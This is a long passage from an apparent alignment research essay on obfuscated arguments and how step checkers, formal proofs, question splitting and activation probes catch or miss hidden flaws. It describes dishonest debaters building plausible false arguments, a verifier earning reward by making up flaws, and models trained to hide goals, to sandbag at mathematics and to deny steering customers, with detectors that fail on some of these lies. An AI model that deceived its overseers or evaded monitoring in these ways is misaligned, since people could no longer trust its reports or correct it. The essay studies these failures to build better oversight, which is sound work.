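A trained reward model can read the steps instead of a person. Its predictions of human verdicts count as checks, so the lower bound on the number of checks still applies, but each check takes little effort. Checking a million steps is then practical if the author can write them down. The remaining difficulty is that the reward model makes mistakes.

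### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a checker always flags a false step but also flags 2% of sound ones. A judge who rejects every flagged argument would then reject about 73% of sound 64-step arguments, because only 27% would get through without a flag (0.98 to the power of 64).

The obvious remedy is to forgive a flag or two. But an obfuscated argument may contain only one false step, and the judge will forgive that one as well:

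| Flags the judge forgives | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one false step accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 28% |
| 2 | 86% | 64% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% |

By the last row, a checker that read all 64 steps has done slightly worse than the rater who checked 8 of them perfectly.

One could instead make the checker flag fewer steps. If a single flag is enough to reject an argument, a checker that accepts 90% of sound arguments can wrongly flag at most about 0.16% of steps in a 64-step argument, and about 0.01% in a 1,024-step argument. A checker that flags so rarely will presumably miss more false steps, and the steps of an obfuscated argument are already plausible.

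A stable argument still holds when a few of its steps are wrongly flagged. If the model claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, a 2% rate of false alarms removes one or two papers and still leaves a majority. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, so the judge can safely accept the argument despite a few flags.

Reward models usually give probabilities rather than flags, and *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the steps to score a whole solution. This treats errors as independent, so a false argument can score higher than a sound one. Suppose a checker knows that an argument's conclusion is false but not which of its 64 steps is wrong. It gives each step a 63 in 64 chance of being correct, and the product is about 36%, even though the checker knows the chance that all of them are correct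 is zero. A sound argument of the same length whose steps each get 98% scores 27%.

### How current checkers do

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives a real example of the trade-off, using 21 proofs that experts had verified or found invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. The two it missed presented incorrect facts, from areas of mathematics where the model's knowledge was weak, in a tidy, rigorous format. A stricter system that checked each step and traced each outside fact rejected all 10, but it also failed to verify 3 valid proofs. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, so the rates mean little.

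*Hard2Verify* is a larger test. It uses proofs that frontier models wrote for 80 olympiad-level and Putnam problems (the Putnam is an undergraduate competition), with every step labeled by people. Pandit and colleagues ran 29 checkers on it and found that, apart from a few standouts, the open-source ones did worse than the closed ones. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the same proofs and scores a checker by recall (the share of wrong steps it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are right). Both scores depend on the human labels. If none of the labelers could find an error, the answer key would list that step as correct, and a checker that flagged it would get a lower precision score. So these benchmarks measure how often checkers miss flaws that the labelers found. The tests of debate and of human raters also measure missed flaws.

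Some labels instead mark correct steps as wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a step checker without human labelers by translating each step into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In one example, a solution correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The translation referred to this fact in a form that the installed version of Lean's library didn't accept, so the step was labeled as a misapplied theorem in the training data. On another benchmark, the number of flags the checker placed before the first marked error rose from 158 to 379 across three training snapshots. The researchers think this is mostly because the checker flags missing justifications that the benchmark doesn't count as errors, but they say they haven't tested that explanation.

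Outside mathematics, it is harder even to say what a correct step is. *PRO-Step* (2026) labels the steps of a model that searches documents to answer questions. An audit with a frontier model measured agreement between labels using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The labelers were judging whether a reasoning step added "new useful information", which is vaguer than whether it was true, and reasoning steps were only a tenth of the audit. Still, arguments about physics or policy consist mostly of intermediate reasoning, so a false alarm rate of 2% looks optimistic for them.

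### A critic for the critic

False alarms are easier to deal with than missed errors, because someone can check whether the alleged error exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek built the training method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* around this. They trained a verifier to read a proof, list its specific faults and give the whole proof a score of 1, 0.5 or 0. At first they rewarded it only for matching the scores of mathematical experts, so it could earn the reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and making up the flaw. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

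In the 64-step example, adding a second check of this kind gives much better results than any row in the table. Suppose the meta-verifier dismisses 95% of false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 10% of real ones. The false alarm rate then falls from 2% to 0.1% per step. A judge who rejects any argument that still has a flag will accept about 94% of sound arguments and 9% of false ones.

That calculation assumes the verifier flagged the false step. Shao and colleagues make this more likely by running the verifier many times on each proof. If enough analyses report a serious problem and the meta-verifier confirms them, the proof gets a low score. If no analysis finds a confirmed problem, the proof gets a 1, meaning complete and rigorous. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced the human ones, and quality checks showed they agreed well with expert judgment. For the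 hardest problems, the system rewrote its proofs until one passed all 64 attempts to find a fault, or for up to 16 rounds.

If a verifier has a 10% chance of finding a given flaw in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 64 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1%, the overall chance falls to 47%. More attempts don't help if the verifier can't find the flaw at all, and copies of one model probably miss many of the same flaws.

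Experts graded the system's final proofs and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90, and full marks on 5 of the 6 problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. An expert can read these proofs from start to finish and so can find their flaws. But if a false proof is so obfuscated that nobody finds its flaw, the labeling rule would give it the top label, and the model that wrote it would get the top reward.

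*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reasonably describes this training as debate-like, because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Once a step checker has to name faults and defend them, process supervision and debate become hard to tell apart, and both miss any flaw that no critic can name.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Lean removes the problem altogether for arguments that someone has managed to write in it. A small program checks every step against fixed rules, however plausible the step looks, so a chain of a million steps is as reliable as a chain of ten. A dishonest author can still write "A" and "A implies F", where F is false and A seems as likely to be true as false. But Lean requires a proof of each, and one of them has no proof, even if the author doesn't know which.

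Lean can reject a correct argument, as the example from *LeanPRM* shows. All the difficulty falls on the author, who has to supply every detail in the right form. AI authors can now do this surprisingly quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. According to company figures repeated in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

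People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Quartz (2026) reported that in August OpenAI released ten results with a 249-page manuscript and complete Lean proofs. A reader who trusts Lean and only wants to know what has been proved can skip the proofs and read the formal statements and the definitions they rely on.

OpenAI's next large release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, and only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day later the company withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from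 it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit found the mistakes, while Infobae says outside experts did.

Either way, someone could point to the wrong sign, so this was a missed flaw. The manuscripts were also not obfuscated arguments in the strict sense, since as far as anyone has reported, the model had no information that any of its conclusions were false. But readers of the manuscripts without Lean proofs are in much the same position as a judge facing an obfuscated argument. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, but nobody can yet say which proofs those are. Reading all the manuscripts is not realistic. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts near his own field and found seven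 of them relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out.

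Even when a proof has been checked in Lean, the written version may make a different argument. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. At one point the two split the same integral differently, and the code then derives a bound in another way, while the paper cites earlier work for it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the written proof, which anyone who wants to build on the paper's methods still has to check.

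Most arguments that people want help with can't be fully formalized in Lean. A computer can check the derivation of the Bernoulli principle, but a person has to judge whether the principle applies to these two pipes. Partial formalization still helps, because it leaves fewer steps that could contain an error. If Lean verifies 40 of the 64 steps, the false one must be among the other 24, and a judge with 8 checks finds it 33% of the time instead of 12.5%. If Lean verifies 56, the judge can check all the rest. This assumes that the formal versions of those steps match the written ones, which somebody also has to check, as the Navier–Stokes paper shows.

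### Steps that the model may not have followed

A common objection to process supervision is that a model's written steps may not be the reasoning it used. The model can reach an answer some other way and then write a derivation that labelers will like. Rewarding good-looking steps would then teach it to write more appealing derivations without changing how it reaches its answers.

This matters less than it seems if the question is whether the conclusion is true. If a person or a computer has correctly checked every step of a proof, the proof is valid regardless of how its author came to believe the theorem. Mathematicians often find a result one way and publish it another way, and this doesn't count against the proof.

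But this reply only works if the judge checks every step. A judge who has checked 8 of 64 steps is trusting the other 56, so it matters how the model produced them. If it started from the conclusion and wrote the steps afterwards, they only had to look right, and the judge has less reason to trust them than if the model had used them to reach the conclusion. Every obfuscated argument is built backwards in this way, but so are many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano's experts reached their answers by physical intuition and built the step-by-step case afterwards, so a judge who rejected all such arguments would have rejected theirs too.

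The reply also applies only to conclusions. When an AI agent proposes a software change, the reviewer may want to know why it chose that change over another. Every step of the agent's written justification can be true even if the justification leaves out the real reason.

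## Splitting a question into smaller questions

In process supervision, people check reasoning that a model has already written. In amplification, a person decides how to divide up the reasoning and a model fills in the parts. Barnes thinks flaws can stay hidden in amplification too, even though no AI argues for a conclusion, because a person can split a question badly without noticing.

### How the training works

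*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes training a model in repeated cycles. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion, and the person writes another. After a fixed number of subquestions, the person answers the original question. The model then trains on the original question and the person's answer, so that it learns to give that answer directly. At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. In the next cycle the person has a slightly better assistant and can answer slightly harder questions. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and it then produces the training data.

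In one of the paper's test problems, a table sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and the model has to find where a given number ends up after, for example, 32 moves. The splitter divides this into two questions, first where 16 moves lead and then where 16 more lead from there. Once the model can handle 2 or 3 moves, it can learn 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, and so on.

The subquestions form a tree, but each training cycle covers only one level of it. The lower levels are present only in what the model learned in earlier cycles, and the trained model may reach its answers without working through them.

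### Questions the model can't answer

When a reader of the 2020 post asked how obfuscated arguments affect amplification, Barnes answered that their counterpart is a split that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. She said people can't always distinguish a tree with a bad split and a wrong answer from one with a good split and a right answer without unpacking the entire tree. She planned a longer post on this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it.

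For example, suppose a person wants to know whether the number RSA-2048 has prime factors. They divide the possible values of the smaller factor into 64 ranges, all equally likely to contain it, and ask the model whether each range contains a factor. The model can't factor the number, so its best guess is "no" every time, which is right for 63 of the 64 ranges. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, although nobody tried to deceive anyone.

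Asking for probabilities would help in this case. The model would give each of the 64 ranges a 1 in 64 chance of containing the smaller factor. Since only one range can contain it, the person can add up the chances and conclude that one of the ranges certainly does. But they can do this only because they know exactly how the 64 answers depend on one another, which they wouldn't know in an argument about icebergs.

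The person could also decline to answer. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the splitter returned a question mark when the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. A person who did this whenever any subanswer was uncertain would never accept the false conclusion about RSA-2048, but would also reject most sound trees, because few answers to interesting questions are certain. Prover-estimator debate makes a similar tradeoff.

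### Ordinary mistakes add up too

A tree can also fail when the model can answer every subquestion. Suppose a conclusion needs 64 correct subanswers, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. All 64 are right in about 53% of trees. If each question splits into four, the chance that all the subanswers an answer rests on are right falls from 99% at the bottom of the tree to 96%, 85% and finally 53% at the top. In the other 47% of trees, the conclusion may still be true, but the tree doesn't fully support it. To raise the 53% to 90%, the model would have to get each subanswer right about 99.84% of the time.

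These mistakes also make it harder to recognize a bad split. A person who checks 8 of the 64 subanswers finds no mistake in about 92% of ordinary trees, where each subanswer has a 99% chance of being correct, and in 87.5% of trees with exactly one false answer.

Ordinary mistakes are fairly easy to reduce. If three copies of the model answer each subquestion and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and all 64 answers are right in about 98% of trees. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that takes advantage of this by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. The system also discards outputs whose form suggests a higher risk of error, especially errors that several outputs might share.

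Voting doesn't help with the split of RSA-2048, because every copy answers "no" for every range.

### Who chooses the split

Rohin Shah, who summarized Barnes and Christiano's post for an AI alignment newsletter, agreed that amplification would give a wrong answer if the person happened to choose an obfuscated split. He wasn't sure whether this would be a problem in practice. He thought techniques for making models robust might deal with it, but said he was very confused about the whole question.

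There is good reason to doubt that it would happen often. In amplification, a person who wants the right answer chooses the subquestions, whereas a dishonest debater chooses the steps of its own argument. Christiano and colleagues also point out that independent copies of the model answer the subquestions, while a debater has been trained to defend a particular answer to the main question.

Nobody would write the coin-flip construction by accident, since it takes dozens of statements that are each about 50% likely to be true. An accidental bad split will probably contain several false answers or a question that looks too hard for the model, either of which would make it easier to notice. So amplification with an honest splitter should produce fewer obfuscated trees than debate with a dishonest debater. It would still produce some, and they might be hard to recognize, because the honest arguments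 in the physics experiments were also long and fragile.

This advantage shrinks as people let models do the splitting. Christiano and colleagues expected that a very sophisticated model might eventually choose the subquestions itself. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that people who fix the split in advance can add checks for the model's known weaknesses but can't adapt the split to each input, which makes it attractive to let the model choose.

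Even when a person writes every subquestion, the model's answers can also influence which ones they ask next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* accounts for this by requiring its limit on errors to hold whatever course the conversation has taken. A model that favored a certain conclusion could use its early answers to lead the person towards questions that neither of them can settle.

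Misleading splits would be a greater concern if the splitter were trained by reward. In the 2018 experiments the model learned by imitation, which doesn't reward misleading splits. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would use the person's combined answers to learn a reward function, and train the model to maximize it. The nonprofit Ought, which studied how to divide thinking among people, gave a reason for this in *What we do and why* (2019). When a model can't imitate a demonstration exactly, training needs some measure of which imperfect attempts are better, and a reward provides one.

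If a model chooses the subquestions and earns a reward when a rater approves the final answer, it has much the same incentive as a dishonest debater but faces no opponent.

Designers can limit this by rewarding each part of the work separately. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did so in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had summarized the whole book. Each summary earned its own reward, so the model earned no extra reward for a passage summary that made the book summary look better. A fixed rule divided up the text, so no model had to be trained to do it. To train one, designers would have to decide what makes a split good. They could check whether it leads to a good final answer, but people use amplification because they can't judge the final answer directly.

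### Nobody whose task is to object

If the person planning a holiday forgets to ask about the passport, none of the copies will mention it, because each answers only the question it was given. In a debate, the AI defending the rival destination has a reason to bring it up. A person using amplification can ask for criticism. When Christiano and colleagues compare two designs for a transit system, one of their subquestions is about the risks of each. But someone has to think to ask, and under imitation training a copy isn't rewarded for finding a problem everyone else missed. Amplification therefore probably lets through more overlooked flaws than debate does.

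The lack of an opponent matters less when nobody can locate the flaws, though an honest debater would at least say that the conclusion was false. In the RSA-2048 example, the model could run a primality test and report that the number has factors, but the person asked only about ranges. If the false conclusion then goes into the training data, the model learns to repeat it.

A person can guard against mistakes by splitting the same question in a second way and comparing the answers. If they differ, at least one tree of smaller questions contains a mistake, although the person still doesn't know which tree or where in it. This disagreement is better evidence of a flaw than a debater's claim that one exists somewhere, because copies trained by imitation gain nothing by disagreeing. But comparing trees can't expose a mistake that appears in both.

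Ought began by splitting questions into smaller ones and later added opponents. At first, its participants broke a task into easier ones, delegated these and combined the results, but any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. The researchers considered letting experts summarize whole branches and having adversaries choose which branches to open. An adversary would win by finding a place where the split failed. The researchers realized that this was close to judging the answers of competing experts, and they switched to that in March 2019.

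The new trees also grew too large. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the honest and malicious experts agree on one branch to explore and accept each other's answers on the others. Like debate, this relies on the honest expert knowing which branch contains the mistake.

### What the experiments measured

Christiano and colleagues' own tests came closest to pure amplification. They used five computational problems, which a program split into smaller questions. The model learned to solve these problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each additional level of splitting, because each answer depended on several correct answers from the level below. The researchers acknowledged that the tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world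 tasks.

Ought (2020) had people judge arguments about film reviews one step at a time. One expert read a review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, supported by subclaims and quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step. Other participants then judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed. The experiment tested splitting up an evaluation, with an opponent included, rather than amplification as such.

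Participants judged 49 arguments with about four steps each. With settings the researchers chose afterwards to keep out false claims, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With more ordinary settings, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, so small changes in how the researchers combined the judgments had large effects. If four steps are this hard to judge reliably, 99% accuracy on each of 64 steps is optimistic for people working on loosely worded questions.

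For 8 of the 9 false claims that passed, judges hadn't noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that he was glad the film was spreading, but he valued it for its artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotes from the review, and no quote showed the gap. The researchers could explain the flaw afterwards, so this was a flaw that judges missed and the rules made hard to report.

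Owain Evans shared these results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai commented that they "do not seem very conclusive" and that he could find no later update, although Ought had planned further experiments.

Wu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, with about 200 passages per book. Reading and summarizing a book took a person more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. The best model's summaries were on average significantly worse than human ones, though over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the results of any of the separate tasks, because mistakes accumulated from every level.

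Anyone with the tree can easily trace some of these mistakes back to the original text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. But the raters compared each summary only with the text it was based on, so raters higher up the tree would have counted the proposal as correct.

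Omissions are harder to trace. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details gradually suggest love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the summary of the book leaves out the theme. Every chapter summary may be reasonable, with no single step to blame. This is the closest thing in these experiments to an obfuscated argument, but someone who reads the whole book can still say what is missing.

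Wu and colleagues' final large model, which had more training on the whole tree, was noticeably worse than the previous one. They suggested several possible causes but had no good explanation, and couldn't rule out a bug or chance. This was a fault in the training, though, so it is little evidence about whether people can find the false step in an argument.

Recent work hasn't filled this gap. Researchers could report zero errors on the million-step task only because they had some way to check the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) only proposes that people could check the easier parts of a task that is hard to supervise and use those judgments to assess the whole. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), splitting causes failures when the parts are vague or lose their context, and it remains an open question which tasks people can usefully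 split. Wu and colleagues called much the same question open in 2021.

None of these experiments measured how often splitting a question leads to a false answer whose source nobody can find. Part of the reason may be that such experiments need many people. Barnes told Filan that simulating a tree with 30 nodes takes 30 different people, because none of them is allowed to know the whole context, whereas a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. Researchers may have found obfuscation in debate first because debates were easier to run.

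## Reading the model's internals

Raters, debate judges and step checkers all work from text that a model has written, and they fail on an obfuscated argument because nobody can find the flaw in that text. But the model defending the argument internally represents its conclusion as false. If people could read this representation in the model's computations, they could reject the argument without finding the false step.

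### One belief instead of 64 steps

The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text). Researchers record activations for many statements, some that the model believes and some that it doesn't, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose a probe flags 94% of the conclusions that a model knows to be false and 2% of those it believes. A judge who starts out thinking a 64-step argument is equally likely to be sound or false, and sees no flag, can be 94% confident that it is sound. Checking eight steps perfectly and finding no error would leave the judge only 53% confident. With 1,024 steps, the eight checks would give only 50.2%, but the probe would still give 94%. Li and colleagues' limit doesn't apply, because the probe doesn't rely on human answers about the steps.

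Neither debater chooses a probe's score, so the score can also be evidence in cases where an honest debater's claim that there is a flaw somewhere is not.

Reading the model's internals would also let judges use some sound arguments that other protocols reject. For example, prover-estimator debate rejects an honest chain of argument that needs all 64 of its steps. A judge who could see that the AI believes the conclusion, and who trusted its competence in the subject, could still accept the argument. Such a judge could also accept a translation that the model can't justify, as in Barnes's example.

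All this works only if the probe is applied to the right statement. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. In an obfuscated argument, only the conclusion fits this definition. The AI thinks each of the 64 steps has a 63 in 64 chance of being true, so a probe that checked each step would probably find nothing to flag.

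Reading a model's beliefs also requires that the model has formed them. A model that could run a primality test on RSA-2048 but hasn't done so may have no belief about the result, even though it "knows" the answer in Barnes and Christiano's sense. In the amplification example, the copies that answer "no" for each range of factors are all sincere, so probing them would reveal no dishonesty, and people would have to ask the model the original question. Even a perfect probe would miss a false conclusion if no AI knows it is false, as may have been the case with the manuscripts OpenAI withdrew.

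### Belief, or what a careful person would believe

Getting a model to reveal what it knows is a general problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Probes are hard to train for this because researchers can only label statements that they can check. Among those statements, the ones that a capable model believes are false are mostly the ones that a careful person would also judge false. A probe can therefore learn to track either the model's belief or the person's and score equally well in training. The two beliefs differ in an obfuscated argument, where the model disbelieves the conclusion but a careful person with 8 checks accepts it 87.5% of the time. A probe that had learned to track the person's belief would fail to flag the argument.

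*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an exact case of such an ambiguity. A probe fitted only on examples where the model complied could not tell the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. A simple classifier could have recovered the truth from the activations, but the probe could not learn to single it out from those training examples.

Probes also often learn something narrower than researchers intended. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from the model's fourth layer onwards. When "not" was added to the same facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 were wrong nearly every time, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, explained 70.6% of the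 variation in their performance.

Two findings are more worrying for detecting obfuscated arguments. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A model trained to win over judges might lie in a similar way. Probes transferred better between sycophantic lying and the other kinds in models that hadn't yet had chat training, so chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like the other kinds. However, a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them.

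The other finding comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which used probes on models playing people from the past. The probes ranked true statements above false ones very well, but the researchers warn that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. The falsehoods people believed in earlier eras were plausible, unlike the plain factual errors in the probes' training data. An obfuscated argument also reaches a plausible falsehood, through 64 coherent steps.

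### The same words, true from one model and false from another

The best reply to this worry is an experiment in which the text alone can't reveal whether the model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research organization FAR.AI, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts with labels anyone could check. In a typical lie, the model contradicted something established earlier in the same conversation. They then tested the probes on lies that depend on what the particular model believes.

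In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal. One had been trained to pursue the goal and was lying, while the other didn't have it and was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.5%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing would score 50%. A probe that tracked only what a reader would believe could not have distinguished the two denials.

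Another test established what a model believed by asking it an exam question ten times under neutral conditions and keeping the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. The researchers then added a hint that could lead the model to a different answer. On all but the smallest models, the better probes detected almost perfectly whether the final answer matched the original belief. Of their tests, this is the closest to an obfuscated argument, because the model states a conclusion it would otherwise reject. But the test covers only multiple-choice questions with known answers.

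Four months earlier, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) had reported a much more pessimistic result. The researchers trained 13 models to hide something and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they knew what they were hiding. One model had learned to believe that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, but denied having any information about her gender when she asked.

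Detectors that had worked when a prompt told the models to lie mostly failed on these trained lies. For two earlier detectors, balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 81–85% to 50% and 52%. The researchers' own probe, Did-You-Lie, still scored 65%. They also recalculated the main result for a well-known probe that reportedly caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how its threshold was set, it caught 73.2%.

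Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of these same models and added one of their own, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. More varied training data and larger probes may explain much of the improvement. But AUROC, unlike balanced accuracy, doesn't require choosing a threshold in advance, and the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's written reasoning, so the remaining cases were probably clearer.

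The table shows how such detection rates would change the confidence of a judge who starts at 50% and sees no flag. It assumes that the Did-You-Lie probe makes both kinds of error equally often. It also assumes that the rates carry over to the conclusions of long arguments, which none of these experiments tested.

| What the judge relies on | False conclusions flagged | Sound conclusions flagged | Chance that an unflagged argument is sound |
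|---|---|---|---|
| Eight perfect checks of 64 steps | 12.5% | 0% | 53% |
| Did-You-Lie probe, trained lies | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, Bird Labs, business customers | 94% | 2% | 94% |
| The same probe, Bird Labs, free users | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The last row comes from the same Bird Labs model, which behaves normally with free users. It still denies the goal when they ask, but the probe almost never flags the denial. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that in some sense believes it has no hidden goal.

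This could be a serious problem for debate, since a debater assigned the false answer is playing a role. If it adopts the role completely, a probe may indicate that it believes its own case. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can detect a model's "default belief" while it plays a role. This is the position that the ordinary helpful assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The paper excludes every question that the assistant got wrong, so this too is a test on facts that people can check.

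A test that avoids this limitation is hard to find. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can detect some other way. For example, one of the eight hidden-goal models deliberately does badly at mathematics, and the probe reached only 63% on its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not have known about its goal in that setting, since the figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the behavior. They may well be right, but researchers still have to decide whether the probe or the label is wrong when the two disagree.

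A simpler method did just as well on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe they tested most. The probabilities largely revealed the lie, so an AI that had learned to conceal its beliefs better would be a harder test.

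Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Cooney and colleagues consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. A judge who rejects a 64-step argument because of a probe's score alone needs the probe to be nearly as reliable as the strong hope requires.

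Researchers could test the relevant case more directly by having a model use the coin-flip construction to defend conclusions that they can separately show are false. They would also need to confirm under neutral conditions that the model knows the conclusions are false. To pass, the probe would have to flag the conclusions while experts failed to find the false steps. This would at least show whether a long and plausible argument makes the model's belief harder to read.

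### An explanation is also a long argument

A probe gives a score without a reason. Someone who doesn't trust the score might want an account of how the model represents the belief, what the model does with it, and whether anything elsewhere in the network counteracts it. For a large model, this account could contain a million claims about what individual components do. People can't check them all, and if one is wrong, the account might miss the part that matters. The account would have the same weakness as an obfuscated argument, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone.

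In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach will lead to highly reliable safeguards. He used to think interpretability was a realistic path to them, because an AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computations. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but it is very hard to show that a model contains none, and Nanda asks whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough.

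To get around this, a commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another participant agreed in principle, but said existing explanations cover more like 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain. A further reply raised the problem of obfuscation almost directly: even at 99.9%, the explanation would involve a very long list of small rules, and nobody knows what might emerge from "combining many things that individually make sense".

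The strongest answer to this problem is that people can check an explanation's predictions instead of checking each of its claims. If an explanation of a model correctly predicts how the model behaves on new inputs, or what happens when researchers disable a component, this supports the whole explanation at once. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, works on heuristic arguments, which are looser than proofs and can be overturned by new considerations. According to Pfau and Irving, ARC is looking for a way to score explanations of any form, based on ideas such as description length. Roughly, an explanation scores well if it is short and leaves little of the model's behavior unexplained.

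Testing an explanation by its predictions works less well for rare behavior. Suppose an explanation is accurate except when the model deceives people, which happens on one input in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random inputs would include no such case about 90% of the time. The explanation would then get an excellent score despite being wrong about deception, which is what people wanted to understand. A score that measures how much remains unexplained would barely reflect the error either.

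People may not need a complete explanation to read a single belief, though. Several probes of different kinds, a neutral question to the same model, and an experiment that alters the activations could all support the same conclusion, which would then hold up even if one piece of evidence turned out to be wrong. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of potential evidence in models of modest size. Its best probes distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with more than 90% accuracy. When the researchers removed the pattern that a probe had used, they could find another, and in two models they found nearly 100. But probes trained on the same labels may all have learned the same wrong thing, so these patterns shouldn't be counted as independent pieces of evidence.

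Nanda's own team has moved away from complete explanations. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described its new focus on work that researchers can test on today's models. One of his reasons was an Anthropic study of whether a model had detected that it was being tested, in which a simple change to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

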